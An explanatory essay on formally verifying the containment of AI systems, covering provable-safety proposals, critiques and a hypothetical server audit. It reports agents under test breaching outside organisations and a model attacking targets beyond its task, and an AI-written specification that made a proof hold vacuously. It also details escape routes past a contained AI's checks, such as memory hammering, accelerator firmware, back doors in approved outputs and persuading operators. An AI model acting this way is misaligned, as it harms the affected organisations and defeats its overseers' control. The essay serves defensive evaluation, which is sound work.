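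Proofs about hardware and kernels support only the claim about which channels a program can use. If a program may write to a buffer for outgoing messages, an integrity theorem holds whatever the program writes there. Suppose an AI system hides a back door in an update it writes for a company's website. Every theorem about the hypervisor remains true when the update leaves through the approved channel and an employee installs it.

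### The case for provable safety

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is the only sure way to control AI systems more intelligent than people, because even such systems cannot do what is provably impossible. Under their plan, people would write specifications, and AI systems would write software and machine-checkable proofs that it meets them. Hardware would run only software that has such a proof, and devices such as drones and DNA synthesisers would check for one before acting.

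They expect most deployed software to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. AI systems would discover useful algorithms, and other tools would turn these into code. Tegmark described a small example in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. He and a colleague trained a network to add binary numbers, automatically extracted its method as Python code, and used the verification language Dafny to prove the code correct for all numbers. Tegmark's stated aim is to make harm "impossible according to the laws of physics". The theorem about addition is much weaker than that and, like the proof about the 64-bit adder, does not cover the physical machine.

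One argument for provable containment is that proofs are far easier to check than to find. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a proof checker written in 300 lines of Python. A checker of that size would be easier to trust than Lean's core, which accepted false proofs until July 2026.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI system may find it. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every situation permitted by a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms, and on the fact that a computer has only finitely many states.

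In a finite mathematical model, a safety property that has no proof must be false. Either some run violates the property, or checking every run would prove it, though that proof might be impossibly long. In practice, engineers know only that they have not found a proof, and the system may still be safe. The lock whose counter stops at 1,000, for example, was safe before anyone supplied the invariant. Nor does a proof guarantee that a real machine is safe, as Rowhammer shows.

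Tegmark and Omohundro recognise the problem of physical attacks. They want proofs that a device will detect every physically possible attack in time to erase its keys. They mention Intel's SGX as one existing way to protect secrets, but say that guaranteed security would require precise proofs about the hardware and the attacker. The TEE.fail attack, which stole SGX's attestation key, later supported their caution.

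Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, present a broader framework, with both Tegmark and Omohundro among its authors. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm.

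An output takes effect only if the verifier approves it. The framework therefore addresses content, but the result is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple estimate of this. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each of *n* steps, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

If each step of a plan has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, a thousand-step plan has about a 37 percent chance of finishing without one. One proposed safeguard is to approve the system for short periods, watch for signs that the world model is wrong, and switch to a trustworthy backup if any appear. Attackers have broken formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware.

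### A proof about the software around an agent

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) makes a more limited claim that an evaluator can check now. An AI agent acts by requesting actions, such as reading a file, from a program called an agentic framework. The paper proves a property of this framework rather than of the AI model. The proof treats the model as a procedure with no body that may return any action of a fixed type, so the result covers every AI model, whether or not it is trying to cause harm.

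They applied this to PocketFlow, a very small framework, with four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only in one folder and call only listed tools, and it limits the number of steps. When the framework is in state *s* and receives action *a*, it causes an outside event *e* and moves to state *s*′. The policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) that must hold at every step. For a refused action, *e* is an event with no effect. AI models wrote the specifications and proofs. The proofs use forward simulation, as seL4's do, and Dafny checked each path in a few seconds.

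Moon and Varshney describe the guarantee as independent of how capable the AI model is. This is true of the theorem, but applying it to a running agent requires assuming that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the verified interface, which they call effect exclusivity. If the policy compares file names, for example, and the permitted folder contains a link to a file elsewhere, the agent may read something the policy was meant to protect. The proof also doesn't cover the Python runtime, the sandbox, the kernel or the hardware. The agent's ability doesn't affect whether effect exclusivity holds, but if it doesn't hold, a more capable agent is more likely to discover that.

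The guarantee also weakens as the list of allowed actions broadens. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that if an agent may call a general command shell, the proof establishes very little. The proof does not cover the truthfulness or other properties of what the agent writes.

In one experiment, an AI model wrote the specification with access to the framework's code, and the resulting proof had a gap. The standard template for safety properties did not fit an agent that retrieves documents, so the AI model left the relevant field unused. The policy about that field then held trivially because no run ever put anything in it. Dafny accepted the proof, and three extra checks designed to catch bad specifications also failed to detect the problem. An evaluator can guard against this by asking for an example of an action that each rule in the policy blocks.

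### Hardware for an agent that has already escaped

Other projects deal with the layers that Moon and Varshney leave out. *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (2026) uses an automatic solver to check for arithmetic flaws in the source code of AI sandboxes, and describes the result as less complete than seL4's functional correctness. *Coding Agents in KVM* (2026) cites a £3.2 million project, led by the University of Surrey with partners in Sheffield and Melbourne, to develop a provably secure sandbox for AI agents.

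*Airlock* (2026) assumes that the agent has broken out of its sandbox and taken over the operating system underneath. Its design puts the supervisor, which enforces the policy and keeps the logs, in a confidential virtual machine.

This removes much software from the TCB, but it makes the escaped agent the malicious host that a TEE must withstand. The migration flaw in Intel's TDX and the *TDXRay* attack show how much such a host may achieve. A host can also stop a confidential machine at any time, so the evaluator should check that the agent loses access to the network and its tools whenever the supervisor stops.

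### Objections and replies

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, names Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* as the two most substantive critiques. Omohundro has replied to both.

Dickson's central objection is that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make its landing software fail, but this did not guarantee a safe landing. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave the other 80 percent.

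Attacks such as Spectre and Rowhammer support the objection, but the percentages come from spacecraft accidents and do not carry over to servers. The threat to a server may be an attacker rather than a difficult landing, and containment by channels is much easier to model than a descent through the Martian atmosphere.

Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require predicting its effect on a human body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this proposal would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

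Omohundro answers that nobody intended to predict the effects of arbitrary DNA. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and a gatekeeper in the synthesiser would refuse all others. This design is reasonable and resembles the censor in Rushby's encryption device. But the 2023 paper did call for proofs that designs are safe for humans, so the critics did not invent the stronger claim. A proof about the gatekeeper would show that only listed sequences get through, while the board's judgement that those sequences are safe would remain unproved.

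Hatfield-Dodds objects that even a small AI model has billions of parameters, far too many for verification tools. Omohundro agrees that verifying large models directly is unlikely to be practical, and relies on gatekeepers instead. The objection has little force for containment, because the proofs about seL4 and xv6 hold whatever instructions a program executes, so nobody has to understand the program.

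His next objection, which is harder to answer, is that a world model moves the problem rather than solving it, because someone must now show that the world model matches reality. Even a processor as simple as Sancus_V did not match its model. But moving a problem can make it smaller. People who rely on Granite, for instance, have to read its contract and a few other definitions instead of the whole processor design.

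Omohundro's main reply is that AI will soon make proofs easy to produce. The xv6 proof has largely confirmed this for software. Dickson expected AI to help too late to matter, which now looks too pessimistic about proofs of this kind. But a proof still depends on an accurate description of the hardware and a correct specification, and IronFleet and libcrux lacked the latter.

Omohundro also replies that engineers need not verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. Granite is evidence for this, although it is far simpler than a commercial processor. The failures of commercial processors are only weak evidence against it, because their designers aimed for speed and never tried to make a complete proof possible. Nobody knows how much speed a verifiable processor for AI would lose. Omohundro says that proofs against physical attack would have to go beyond current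 practice.

Hatfield-Dodds's last objection concerns the content of an AI system's answers. He points out that even a system that only answers questions, as some advocates want, can act if a user's program repeatedly asks it what to do next and carries out the answer. The system still has only one channel, and every proof about that channel still holds.

### An audit of one server

A hypothetical server has one main processor and eight accelerators, the chips that do most of an AI model's arithmetic. A verified hypervisor runs two virtual machines. One holds the AI model, the software that runs it, and all eight accelerators. The other holds a gateway that checks and logs messages, and it alone controls the network card. The vendor claims that the AI model can affect the outside world only by sending messages to the gateway.

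The evaluator should assume that the attacker can run any code in the AI model's virtual machine. An AI model that only produces text cannot do this by itself, but a tool or a bug in the surrounding software may allow it to.

The theorem that the vendor needs has an integrity part and a secrecy part. Let *G* be the gateway's memory and *B* the buffer within it for incoming messages. For any code in the AI model's machine and any sequence of calls to the hypervisor, each step taken by that machine, or by the hypervisor on its behalf, must satisfy

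*m*′(*a*) = *m*(*a*) for every address *a* in *G* but outside *B*.

The secrecy part is noninterference, with the gateway's keys as the secret. An attacker who obtained those keys could impersonate the gateway from elsewhere.

The table lists the assumptions that connect this theorem to the claim. Where the table refers to an existing product, the imaginary server uses something similar.

| Part of the TCB | What must be true | Status |
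|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor | The proof covers this build and every call available to the attacker | Partly proved. The proofs of Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine do not yet cover the management of PCI devices, which typically include accelerators |
| Main processor | It follows its ISA, and its timing does not reveal the gateway's keys | Manufacturers have proved parts of the first condition. The second needs separate defences |
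| Start-up | Firmware and management processors load the proved hypervisor and do not interfere with it | Attestation can identify the hypervisor. The firmware is largely trusted without proof |
| DMA | The IOMMU keeps the accelerators out of the gateway's and hypervisor's memory | Trusted. No verified configuration of seL4 takes an IOMMU into account |
| Accelerators | Their firmware and direct links provide no other way out | Trusted without proof |
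| Memory | A cell changes only when a program writes to it | False for some DDR5 modules and graphics cards |
| Network | The gateway is the only route out, and it enforces its rules | Testable. Engineers could also prove parts of the gateway's code |
| Operators | They configure the server correctly and do not bypass the gateway | Depends on people and procedures |

If the accelerators' driver runs inside the AI model's virtual machine, a bug in it gives the attacker nothing beyond what the audit already assumes they have. If the host runs the driver, the driver is part of the TCB, and *GPUBreach* showed how data from a graphics card can corrupt a driver.

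Accelerator firmware is harder to exclude. The attacker may be able to alter it, and the change could still be there when the accelerators pass to another customer. Fast links between accelerators can also carry data that bypasses the main processor and its IOMMU. The evaluator should ask where every link ends and how the owner restores the firmware between customers.

The assumption about memory needs attention first, because it is known to be false and so cannot support the vendor's claim. The owner could choose memory that has withstood current attacks, or separate the two machines' data by more memory rows than the attacks can reach. Either measure would make the assumption plausible but would not prove it.

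Operators are on the list because they can undo everything listed above them, and no proof about the hypervisor covers their actions. They may open a second network connection to fix a fault, run a script that the AI model has written, or carry a file out of the building. Tegmark and Omohundro expect very capable AI systems to persuade, bribe or blackmail people.

### Adding up the assumptions

Suppose that each of the eight assumptions has a 99 percent chance of being true and that they are independent. The chance that all of them are true is

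0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92.

If a system's containment rests on eight independent assumptions, each 95 percent likely to be true, the probability that all eight are true is 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66. Assumptions that each look safe can therefore leave about a one-in-three chance that at least one is false. The 95 percent is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real probabilities.

Treating a proof's assumptions as independent is misleading when someone is searching for the weakest one. Without an attacker, a false assumption causes harm only if ordinary use happens to expose it. The Pentium's division bug was very unlikely to cause an accident. But if a security check had depended on that division, an attacker could have supplied one of the bad values and would almost certainly have succeeded.

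The attacker can also try the assumptions one at a time, starting with those that have the least evidence behind them. Seven failed attempts do not make the eighth less likely to succeed, and may teach the attacker something useful. The attacker can combine weaknesses too, as *GPUBreach* did. An attack that works on one server will probably work on every other server with the same parts.

This weakens backup defences most. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/*n*, both fail at a rate of at most 1/*n*². Two independent sandboxes that each fail one time in a hundred would both fail one time in ten thousand. But if both depend on the same Linux kernel, a single kernel flaw can defeat both, and the second sandbox may add almost no protection.

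AI agents have already shown some ability to search in this way. In 2026, agents under test reached real organisations' systems, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In Anthropic's case, the test environments were misconfigured. There is no sign that any of the environments involved had been formally verified. *Airlock* likewise attributes agents' escapes from containers and virtual machines to misconfigurations and implementation bugs. These cases are therefore a warning about ordinary sandboxes and the people who set them up, but they do not test verified sandboxes.

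The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that an evaluator should plan for an attacker that looks beyond its assigned task and keeps improving. The result does not show that an AI model could break a verified hypervisor, because none of the targets was one.

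The owner of the imaginary server could remove assumptions instead of trying to raise each one from 95 to 99 percent. The simplest change is to put the gateway on a separate computer, connected to the AI model's server by one cable, like the separate machines that Rushby's separation kernel was meant to imitate. The attacker could no longer run code on the gateway's processor, hammer its memory or reach it by DMA, and the claim would no longer depend on the hypervisor. It would still depend on the gateway's software, the network and the operators, and someone would still have to decide which messages the gateway should let through.
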